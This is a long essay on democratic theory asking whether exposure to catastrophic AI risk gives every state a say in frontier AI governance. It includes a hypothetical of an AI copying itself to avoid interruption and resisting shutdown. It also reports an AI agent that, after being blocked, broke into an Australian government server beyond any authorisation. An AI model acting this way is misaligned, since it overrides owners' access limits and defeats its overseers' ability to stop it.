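# The all-affected principle and every state's claim to a voice on catastrophic AI risk

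## Who builds frontier AI, who bears the risk and who takes part in governing it

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and institutions that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The sharpest disputes now concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, answer a medical question and operate other programs for its user, while older AI systems mostly did one job each, such as reading postcodes on envelopes. As newer systems overtake older ones, the list of products covered by a rule for frontier AI changes.

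The list of countries that host frontier developers changes much more slowly. These developers "are basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China, according to Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the United Nations (UN), in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a set of UN News interviews. The reasons are mostly money, computing power and people. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model will reach a billion dollars by 2027. They add that the United States alone has almost half of the world's data centres and attracts the largest share of elite researchers, while only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. A state that hosts frontier developers is a frontier state, and very few states are.

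### What could go wrong, and for whom

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, collapse of essential systems or human extinction. Such harm could happen in two main ways. In misuse, a person directs the system towards the harm. For example, a small group with no training in virology could get a model to coach it through making a lethal, contagious virus. In loss of human control, the system causes harm that nobody wants. For example, a company could give a system access to all its computer networks to finish a long task. The system copies itself onto outside machines because an interruption would stop it from finishing. Engineers later try to shut it down but can't, while it disrupts the power grids and payment networks it has got into. Both examples are hypothetical, and nothing on that scale has happened.

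How likely either is remains disputed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told UN News that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", as Global Issues quotes him. This is weaker than a forecast of disaster and gives no probability, but it does mean that developers are going ahead without an assurance that people would demand of, say, a dam.

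Economists call such a risk an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it, as when a dye works pollutes a river and villages downstream lose their fish. A frontier developer deciding whether a model has had enough testing will weigh its own revenue and reputation. A farmer in Malawi also bears some of the risk but has no say in the decision. A 2024 UN press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warned of AI's impacts "being imposed on most people without their having any say".

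People who have no say in decisions about frontier AI may also be less able to cope with the results. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says that models may come from a few places but the risks can travel anywhere. He cites a count, repeated in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams handle incidents such as cyberattacks, so the count shows a very large gap in the capacity to deal with more ordinary dangers, but it is weak evidence of who would survive a pandemic or a runaway system.

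The usual remedy for a smaller externality is to make whoever caused it pay. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026 about a hypothetical AI agent that hacks a Barbadian bank, and that she favoured holding the laboratory behind the model accountable. That remedy works for a bank, but in a catastrophe the losses would exceed anything a company could pay and many of the claimants would be dead, so any protection must come before the event.

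### Who can restrain a developer now

A frontier developer currently answers chiefly to its own management and to the government of the country where it works. Managers decide what to train, how long to test it and whether to release it. The host government can pass laws, send inspectors or forbid a release, but it chooses how far to use those powers. The US government has so far relied on the companies to regulate themselves. President Donald Trump brought a number of top technology executives together in September 2026, and the agreement they signed focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. China has gone further in law. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists its national measures on generative AI services and on the labelling of synthetic content.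 The two governments also have a dialogue on AI in which no other state has a seat.

Other governments have some leverage because developers want customers. FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that developers should have to accept a set of security principles before they gain access to markets. Mottley wants her government to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Such conditions govern what a state's own residents use, but they do little about harm that originates abroad, such as a virus that someone in another country designs with a model Barbados never let in.

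*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, makes much the same point about law in general. It argues that national rules stop at the border and that the leading companies often have more direct influence over what happens downstream than most countries acting alone. The World Internet Conference, which is based in a frontier state, China, reached a similar view and added that "no nation can remain unaffected". Agreement on this diagnosis is fairly broad, but it does not settle who should hold the power that individual states lack.

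### Where other states can speak

International forums give participating states different degrees of influence. A state with a voice can speak, make proposals and receive an answer, even if it has no vote. A state with a vote has a counted share in a decision, which can still pass against its wishes. A state with a veto can block a decision alone. Most governments have a vote in at least one forum but do not have a veto in any.

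Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so even a powerful state can be outvoted. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes such a case on 26 August 2025. The United States objected to a routine text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, called for a recorded vote and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. The same morning, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus, meaning that no state formally objected. Reaching consensus required concessions. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and asked the others not to mistake this for a retreat on its priorities.

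The Assembly can use such a majority to set up UN bodies, appoint people to them and recommend action to governments. But it cannot oblige a state to pass a law, and it has no authority over companies.

The Security Council can go further. Under the UN Charter, its decisions on threats to international peace can bind every member state. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and any of them can veto a substantive resolution. The Council is the only UN organ that could in theory order a halt to a dangerous line of AI development, but the two main frontier states, where most of that development happens, are permanent members, and either could veto the order. States outside the Council may ask to address it but cannot vote. Walker reports in *Barbados* that Mottley has a wider complaint,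 which is that small island developing states, by her reckoning about a quarter of the world's nations, have no permanent seat.

The AI resolution of August 2025 created two further bodies, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their full mandates. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so their mandates would not cover a catastrophe that began with an AI weapon.

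The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the Assembly appoints for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a state with a national on the Panel has no delegate there. Their main product is an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the Panel can present the evidence about a risk to governments but may not tell them how to respond. The Panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

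States meet in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. It convenes once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution gives it seven topics. The first is the development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and the others include gaps in capacity and open-source models. Catastrophic risk is not a separate topic. The UN promised every government an equal seat and developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes – not as observers" in its publicity for the first session, carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

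The word "outcomes" is difficult here because the Dialogue adopts no rules and takes no votes on AI policy. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of what people said. The second session, scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 in New York (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*), comes closest to a decision. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Dialogue meets the speaking and proposing parts of the definition of voice, but nothing in the resolution obliges a frontier state or a developer to answer.

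### The 118 states outside the room

Advocates of a wider say often cite one number. In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence took seven prominent AI governance initiatives and counted which of the UN's 193 member states were party to each. It found that 118 were party to none. The seven were:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from 2019;
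- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies, also from 2019;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024;
- the 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI;
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies;
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, from the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain;
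- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration of 2024, from the summit that followed in South Korea.

Absence from the seven initiatives differed sharply by region. The states that were party to none of them included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states. Another 21 countries were party to only one initiative.

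The Advisory Body counted 118 states that were party to none of the seven initiatives, but it left out regional agreements and everything the UN itself had produced, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. At least one of those resolutions passed unanimously, so including it would have left practically no state in that count. The companion figure, that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, largely reflects which initiatives were chosen, because one is a G7 statement and the seven countries are the G7's members. Being party to an initiative also does not track power over the technology, since Italy is among the seven and China is not. But these problems do little to weaken the figure of 118, because a state needed to be party to only one initiative to avoid being counted, and well over half the world's states were party to none.

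Some of this has changed since 2024. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, still put the number of countries with no meaningful voice in AI governance at more than 100, but the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international forum on AI to bring every UN member state together. However, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, so at least 30 member states did not send one. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in discussions on the subject, according to UA.News.

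The Advisory Body's figure of 118 is based on endorsements of particular texts, while Guterres's 111 counts first appearances at a meeting, so subtracting one from the other does not show that the gap has nearly closed. The Dialogue could not lower the 118 because the Advisory Body's sample excluded UN forums. The newcomers gained a voice in a body that can recommend very little. They still vote in an Assembly that cannot bind a developer, and five states still hold the vetoes.

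Addressing the General Assembly on 24 September 2026, Mottley argued that AI will affect every country and so, in the words Jahangir and Hendrix quote, "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape." She did not mention a vote or a veto in making this demand.

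## What the all-affected principle says, and its rivals

Mottley's step from being affected to having a say rests on the all-affected principle, a claim from democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. It is hard to list the people the principle covers, even though the principle itself sounds almost obvious.

### From Roman law to Robert Dahl

The idea is far older than modern democracy. The Code of Justinian, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, contains the maxim "what touches all must be approved by all". Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, places it in private law, which deals with relations between individuals, so it did not begin as a rule about who should govern. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote a Latin version with one more word, *similiter*, which limits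 the rule to what touches everyone similarly, and few public decisions affect everyone in the same way. The maxim is still more demanding than the all-affected principle in one respect, because it gives each person a veto rather than only some influence.

Many scholars credit the modern version to Robert Dahl, an American political scientist. In 1970 he proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. According to Fung and Gray, he thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and saw it at work in slogans such as "no taxation without representation". He then listed its awkward consequences. Decisions about schools and zoning affect different residents of the same city, so the electorate might have to change with the topic. If people who pay more tax have more at stake in a decision,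 they might be entitled to more of a say. And a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because American politics affected his country so profoundly.

Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in the remark, which contains two claims. The first is that outsiders have a legitimate complaint when a powerful country's policies upend their lives, which is hard to deny. The second is that they should be able to vote in that country's elections, which in the American case would add billions of people to the electorate and leave US citizens with very little control over their own schools and roads. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and most of the serious disagreement about the principle is over what outsiders should get instead of a vote.

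Dahl's wording also limits the principle to governments. Several contributors to the book that Fung and Gray edited extend it to companies, charities and even individuals. This matters for frontier AI because companies usually decide whether to train or release a model. Under Dahl's wording, a foreigner would have a complaint against the US or Chinese government for allowing the company to go ahead, and the wider wording would add a complaint against the company itself.

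### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Dahl was working on what theorists call the boundary problem. Democracy means rule by the people, but somebody has to decide who the people are, and voting cannot settle it. Arrhenius explains why in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. If two groups disagree about who may take part in a referendum, they could hold an earlier referendum on that question, but they would first have to agree who may take part in that one, and so on without end.

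His main example is Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on the Good Friday Agreement, while the government in London acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would call those boundaries arbitrary, a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and careful vote-counting would not bring them closer to agreement. The same problem arose on a smaller scale when Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges. Only residents of the city could vote, although many of the drivers who would pay lived in the suburbs.

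International bodies have the same problem. Britain chose whom to invite to the 2023 summit at Bletchley, and a vote among the guests could not have shown that the right ones had been invited.

In a pioneering 1983 article on the problem, Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, and Dahl later came to much the same view. Arrhenius is more hopeful. He separates democracy as an ideal, a standard for judging who ought to have power, from democracy as a method, a set of procedures such as majority voting. A method can't be used until there is a group to use it, but an ideal can help identify the right group. He compares this with utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Nobody can calculate the effects of every action on well-being, so a utilitarian may sensibly follow rules of thumb and still use the theory to judge whether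 those rules are good. The all-affected principle could likewise serve as a standard for judging electorates rather than a procedure for drawing up the electoral roll.

### Goodin's road to a worldwide electorate

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, gave the principle its best-known defence in 2007. According to a blogger's page-by-page notes on the article, *Goodin, Robert. "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives"* (2021), he began by arguing that some electorates must be better than others, since otherwise Rhodesia, which restricted voting by race, would count as a democracy. Most electorates follow nationality, which usually rests on common territory or history. Those things seem to matter because people who live close together keep affecting one another's lives. If so, territory is only a stand-in for interlocking interests, and an electorate should follow the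 interests themselves.

A vote cannot be limited to the people a decision actually affects, because nobody can tell who they are until the decision has been made. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with two people and two options. One option would change only A's life and the other would change only B's. If the first option wins, only A should have voted, and if the second wins, only B should have. The list of voters therefore depends on the result of the vote itself. Most people would want to say that A and B both had something at stake, whichever option won.

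Goodin therefore widened the principle to everyone possibly affected. His version takes the present state of affairs as the baseline and includes anyone whose position would change under any outcome the decision could have. That deals with A and B, but somebody also chose which two options to put before them, and that choice has its own effects. A town voting on whether to repave its square could have voted to send the money to a hospital in Bolivia. Any dollar could go to some other purpose, so nearly everyone alive could gain from nearly any decision. Goodin accepted this conclusion, writing that in principle we should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...", as Lagerspetz quotes him.

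Goodin was not worried about giving votes to people with nothing at stake. If a decision matters to 1,000 people and a million others with no interest in the result also vote, he argued, the million will vote more or less at random, their votes will cancel out and the 1,000 will decide. But random votes rarely cancel out exactly. When a million people vote by tossing a coin, the typical gap between the two sides is about 1,000 votes, so chance alone would defeat the 1,000 about one time in six, even if they all agreed. Lagerspetz objects, more seriously, that people with nothing at stake vote on prejudice, on mistaken ideas of their interests or on a wish to run other people's lives, rather than at random. If Goodin were right, a small nation would lose nothing when a large neighbour annexed it, so long as its people kept their votes.

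Goodin conceded that a worldwide electorate was out of reach. According to the blogger's notes, his fallback was a globally agreed body of law under which people harmed by another country's decisions could claim compensation. They would have no part in making those decisions, and compensation afterwards would be of little use if a catastrophe left few people alive to claim it.

Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading makes the principle self-defeating. People adopted the principle to draw boundaries, and this reading implies that ideally there are none. Nor does the principle help with second-best arrangements. If the whole world cannot vote on a question, it does not follow that a state should decide it rather than a town, because the considerations that rule out a worldwide vote may also rule out a national one. This is a good objection to the principle as a general theory of electorates. It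 has much less force for a decision whose worst outcome is the death of everyone, because everyone in the world then has something to lose, which is not true of a zoning dispute.

Goodin's more recent and more modest proposal, in his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), edited by Fung and Gray, keeps local matters with local voters and adds a higher tier of government with limited powers. Everyone outside a state's borders who is affected or bound by its decisions would elect representatives to that tier. He argues that living close together once mattered because it made dealings between people more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain, and that many people now have such dealings with strangers on other continents. An AI catastrophe would affect people about as deeply as anything could, but it is neither frequent nor certain. Goodin does allow for exceptions,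 pointing out that a single, unlikely meeting with an oncologist can matter more to someone than years of contact with the neighbours.

### Which effects count

Defenders of the principle have to decide how likely an effect must be to count, and which interests it must touch. Fung and Gray offer a good test case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire who calls himself T. R. McHooligan sets out to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun in Texas. Some regions get a milder climate and some coasts escape the rising sea, while other places suffer worse storms. Texas does not care, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Fung and Gray then ask whether the losers abroad should have any say if the United States were well governed and its people expected to gain and fully supported him.

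| Version | Who has a claim to influence | Who that is in McHooligan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Actually affected | People whose lives the decision does change | If he fires, everyone whose climate changes; if he does not, nobody |
| Probably affected | People whose lives the decision is likely to change, judged beforehand | People in places where forecasts agree on a change |
| Possibly affected | People whose lives would change under any outcome the decision could have | Everyone |
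| Any interest | People with anything at all to gain or lose | Farmers and coastal families, but also skiers hoping for snow |
| Essential interests only | People whose safety, livelihood or control over their own lives is at stake | Farmers and coastal families, but not the skiers |

The first three rows concern likelihood and the last two concern interests, so a complete version of the principle takes one from each group.

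Limiting influence to those "actually affected" by a decision gives a bizarre result. Suppose foreigners use their influence to stop the gun. The climate stays as it was and the decision changes nobody's life, so they would have been entitled to that influence only if it had failed to protect them.

"Probably affected" avoids this by relying on a forecast. Under Lagerspetz's amended principle, competent adults should have an equal right to take part if, and only if, a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. But then people in a region where the climate models disagree have no claim, even though this uncertainty is part of their complaint. Lagerspetz adds that only harms can create a right to take part. This would exclude the coastal families whom the gun would save, which is hard to accept when they could lose their homes if the gun were banned.

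"Possibly affected" includes everyone, as Fung and Gray intend. Combined with Goodin's point about the agenda, it also gives everyone a say in what else McHooligan might do with his money. Mark Warren tries to limit this expansion in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). He counts only interests in self-development, the chance to develop one's abilities, and self-determination, the chance to govern one's own life, alone and together with others. Food, shelter, education and security qualify, but getting a seat for a new film does not. A person's claim grows with the effect on these interests. Weighting votes to match is a further step, which Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020).

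Warren also thinks that Goodin's worldwide electorate rests on an unnecessary assumption that anyone affected in any way must get an equal vote. People can have influence in other ways, such as public argument, protest, legal standing to bring a claim, or an organisation that speaks for them. A Bangladeshi farmer could have a right to a hearing on the gun without a vote in Texas.

Whether the principle is useful against catastrophic AI risk depends on the version. Under the "actually affected" version, nobody would have a claim until the catastrophe had happened. Under the "probably affected" version, a claim would require a probability that nobody can yet supply. A worldwide say over frontier AI therefore requires the "possibly affected" version. It also requires Warren's restriction to essential interests, which plainly include staying alive, because without that restriction the same reasoning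 would give the whole world a say in every software update.

### Bound by a decision, or only affected by it

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, the narrower claim that only those bound or coerced by a decision are entitled to take part in it. Lagerspetz finds it in the French Revolution, when the early feminist Olympe de Gouges declared that if women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the legislature. She objected that the law could kill women who had no part in making it, which is more specific than objecting that the law affected them. The principle also makes the electoral roll easier to draw up, because a state generally knows whom its laws bind.

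A principle this narrow excludes people whom a law affects but does not bind. A government that sets a fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it changes the catch for everyone who fishes the same waters. Goodin used this case to argue that a law's effects matter more than its formal reach.

The all-subjected principle can also give foreigners a say. In 2008 the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued that a state has no right to control its borders unilaterally. He held that a democratic state owes a justification to everyone it coerces, and that this must include a process in which they can take part. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, since guards can turn foreigners back or detain them, so he concluded that foreigners should have a part in deciding border policy. Goodin's 2024 chapter counts more foreigners among those subject to a state's laws. States have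 long claimed the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for piracy or for counterfeiting their currency, and many now do the same for terrorism. By the all-subjected principle, those foreigners should have a vote at least on those laws.

Suppose a developer in California trains a frontier model, and someone later uses it to make a virus that kills a nurse in Lagos. The decision to go ahead with the training has affected her as badly as any decision could, but nobody has bound or coerced her. The developer gave her no orders, and neither did the US government when it allowed the training. The same would be true if the model came from Hangzhou. On the ordinary reading of the all-subjected principle, she is affected but not subjected, so the principle gives her no claim to a say in the decision.

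There are ways to include the nurse, but each has a drawback. If Congress made it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to strip the safeguards from an American model, that law would bind her and she could claim a say in it, but not in the decision to train the model. A bolder argument, modelled on Abizadeh's, is that the United States is using force to make Nigerians put up with the risk, because American police would stop them if they tried to shut down the Californian data centre themselves. This is true, but states protect every factory and farm in the same way. If that counts as subjection, everyone is subject to nearly everything, and the principle loses the tidiness that made it attractive. Sean Gray, Fung's co-editor, argues instead that influence should follow power, so that people have a say where others are in a position to dominate them. A developer that can expose the nurse to a lethal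 danger whenever it likes does seem to have power over her. But Gray offers this as a reading of the all-affected principle, and it no longer depends on legal subjection.

So her claim depends on whether subjection is the only thing that counts. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, think it is not. They reconstruct the all-subjected principle as sympathetically as they can, find that serious difficulties remain, and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. Warren objects that the all-subjected principle excludes by definition the problems that arise when countries depend on each other, which most need an answer. Lagerspetz criticizes the all-affected principle, but one of his observations supports them. He says that as a middle-aged academic with little property, he could neither obey nor break many of the laws of his own country, Finland. He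 still has a vote there, while the nurse has no say over something that could kill her.

Lagerspetz explains that he has a vote in Finland because the Finnish government acts in its citizens' name, which makes its decisions their business whether or not the laws affect them. He accepts that US decisions may affect him more than Finnish ones do. He thinks this gives him no right to take part in American politics, but it may give the US government a duty to take his interests into account. The nurse could ask for at least the same consideration.

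### Nozick's suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the all-affected principle in 1974. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will deeply affect all four, as well as anyone else who hopes to marry one of them. But nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

The usual reply is that she acts within her rights. A defender of the principle can say that it applies only to decisions open to collective choice, and that a person's marriage is not one of them. Warren goes further and argues that such a vote violates the principle itself, because the point of giving people a say is to protect their control over their own lives, and a vote that could force her into a marriage would destroy that control.

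Anna Stilz, who also has a chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, thinks these replies concede too much. A man who hopes to marry the woman he loves has an essential interest at stake by any normal standard, so Warren's restriction does not exclude him. Giving him a smaller share of the vote than hers would not help, because it is implausible that he should have any share. The woman owes him consideration, such as a kind refusal, but having one's interests considered is different from having a say. Stilz makes the same argument about organisations. The 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016 outnumbered its students and staff, so they could have admitted themselves if they had taken part in the decision. When the Navajo Nation chooses the language of instruction in its schools, textbook salesmen and English teachers have money and jobs at stake, but the choice belongs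 to the Navajo. She argues that in all these cases an account of who has which rights settles who may decide, and the all-affected principle adds nothing.

This is the strongest objection to the principle in its general form, but how far it protects a frontier developer depends on what the developer has a right to do. A rejected suitor had no right to the marriage he hoped for, whereas the nurse in Lagos could lose her life, to which she has as good a right as anyone. Stilz herself limits the right to decide alone in this way. She writes that a self-governing people may not make decisions that significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights, and that cross-border decisions with such effects need regulation. A company can hardly have more freedom than a whole people. A developer can therefore appeal to Nozick's example if training its model carries a negligible chance of mass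 death abroad, but not if the chance is real, so the argument is again about the size of the risk.

But regulation need not give the nurse a share in the decision. *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless* (2021) raises the question of why being affected should give anyone a right to take part. One answer is self-rule, the idea that people should control what happens to them. Stilz is unpersuaded, because one vote among billions controls nothing. Similarly, if a large group of friends votes on what each of them will eat for dinner, none of them gains any freedom.

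Another answer is that including people leads to fairer decisions. Stilz agrees that it often does, but not always. In her example, factories in Peru pollute the air over Bolivia. If the 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians vote together and the Peruvians care mainly about jobs, the pollution continues with a democratic mandate. An international commission might protect the Bolivians better, if it heard representatives of both sides and let them challenge its rulings.

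The Bolivians would then have a voice but no vote. Lagerspetz takes a similar position. He rejects the all-affected principle as a foundation for democracy but keeps a weaker version, in which anyone whose life a decision significantly affects has a presumptive right to a hearing. Depending on the setting, that can include a right to be informed, to be consulted, to appeal or even to demand that the deciders reconsider. So two of the principle's sharper critics would still leave the nurse with some standing, a recognised entitlement to be heard.

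### Is the real wrong inequality?

Zoltan Miklosi accepts that something is wrong in many cases where a decision affects people who had no chance to take part in it. In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012), he argues that inequality fully explains what is wrong, without appeal to their exclusion.

An example with two imaginary countries shows the appeal of this view. They are equally large and equally rich, and each sets its own taxes, which push some jobs across the border. Neither has much to complain about, although neither votes in the other's elections. If one became fifty times richer, its tax changes could wreck the other's economy, while nothing the poorer country did would make any difference in return. The poorer country would then have a serious complaint, even though it would be no more excluded from the other's elections than before and only the inequality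 would have changed.

Much of the anger over frontier AI fits this diagnosis. A decision in California could greatly affect Malawi, which can do almost nothing to affect the United States. But if inequality is the whole problem, the remedy would be to share computing power, skills and money, and a seat in a forum would be irrelevant.

One reply is that exclusion and inequality, which Miklosi separates, overlap. Stilz describes an argument for democracy based on the idea that shutting people out of a decision marks them as inferior, though she leaves open whether it applies globally. If that idea is right, exclusion is itself a form of inequality, and a fairer distribution of chips would not remove it.

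Suppose also that two equally powerful states each host developers whose models carry the same small chance of killing everyone in both countries. People in each would still object that a decision made abroad could kill them. Miklosi could answer that they are objecting to the danger and not to their exclusion. But suppose the two peoples debate the matter and jointly agree to run the same risk for the sake of new medicines. The danger and the balance of power are unchanged, yet much of the complaint has gone, so taking part must have mattered in its own right. Equality could even increase the danger. If every state had its own frontier developers, no country would be uniquely powerless, but the nurse in Lagos would face risks from many more laboratories.

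## Whether exposure to a catastrophic risk gives people a claim, and to what

The nurse in Lagos has a complaint only if training a frontier model really endangers her, and only if being in danger counts as being affected. Mottley's argument at the General Assembly depends on both. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI development exposes people in other countries to catastrophic risk.
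2. Exposure to such a risk counts as being affected by the decisions that create it.
3. Whoever makes a decision owes a say in it to the people it seriously affects.
4. States may exercise that say for their people.
5. So every state has standing in decisions about frontier AI.

The word "say" must mean the same thing throughout the argument. If the third premise supports only a right to a hearing, the conclusion can't be a right to a vote. The conclusion also applies to every state only if the danger reaches every state. Extinction would, but the collapse of one region's power grid would not. The first three premises are about people, so we can assess them before considering states.

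### A harm that did cross a border

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. The agent, an AI system that uses websites and other software to carry out tasks with many steps, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails that the government tabled in parliament, the agent first failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server for the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

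OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when they emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. The government plans to make notification compulsory through a bill due in 2027.

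This supports part of premise 1. A company's actions on one continent affected a government on another, which had no part in the decision and could not have opted out. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so Australia could have banned every OpenAI product and still suffered the breach.

The case provides very little evidence about catastrophic risk, though. Marles called its impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the portal was an old system for aggregate statistics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended,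 but even a hundred incidents like this one would not let anyone estimate the probability of mass death. Fetching statistics through a faulty web page takes far less ability than designing a pandemic virus or keeping control of a power grid while its engineers try to regain it.

Experts disagree about whether frontier development could lead to anything like that. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, concede that scientists have no consensus on the probability of extinction, and they class AI with the risks where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also quote the Chamber of Progress, which opposed a Californian safety bill and said that such scenarios had "no basis in reality".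 They say most people in the field do accept that the risk is above zero. That is true of almost anything, including driving to work, so premise 1 needs a stronger claim. How much stronger depends on what is wrong with exposing people to risk.

### Whether a risk that never materialises affects anyone

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Their calculations ruled the danger out, and they went ahead. William Saunders retells the story in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams and sometimes imagined himself in the physicists' place. Suppose the calculations had been sloppy and the physicists had gone ahead on a hunch, but the atmosphere had still survived. Would the test have affected people in Lagos who went to market that morning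 knowing nothing about it?

An example in Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) makes it harder to deny that people exposed to a risk have a claim, even if their lives went no differently. An engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy transport, and the transport crosses safely. If only results mattered, she would have done the right thing, which few people would accept. Engineers also couldn't find out what they ought to do until it was too late to do it.

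But the bridge example shows only that the engineer acted badly, not that she did anything to the driver. Endangering people can affect them by frightening them. Nozick pointed out that people dread an assault even when they are certain of compensation, and that those who escape it are not compensated for their dread. However, only people who have heard of a danger can fear it, so basing claims on fear would give one to anyone who reads alarming newspapers and none to the people of Lagos in 1945.

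John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues more plausibly that imposing a risk on people diminishes their autonomy by taking away safe options, whether or not an injury follows. If someone buries mines in a field, the villagers lose the option of crossing it safely, even if nobody ever treads on a mine and even if they don't know the mines are there. A risk of extinction is worse in one way, because villagers who learn of the mines can walk round the field, while the nurse in Lagos can't avoid the risk by going somewhere else. But one mine in a field the size of Nigeria would hardly restrict anybody, so Oberdiek's account also applies only if the chance of harm is more than trivial.

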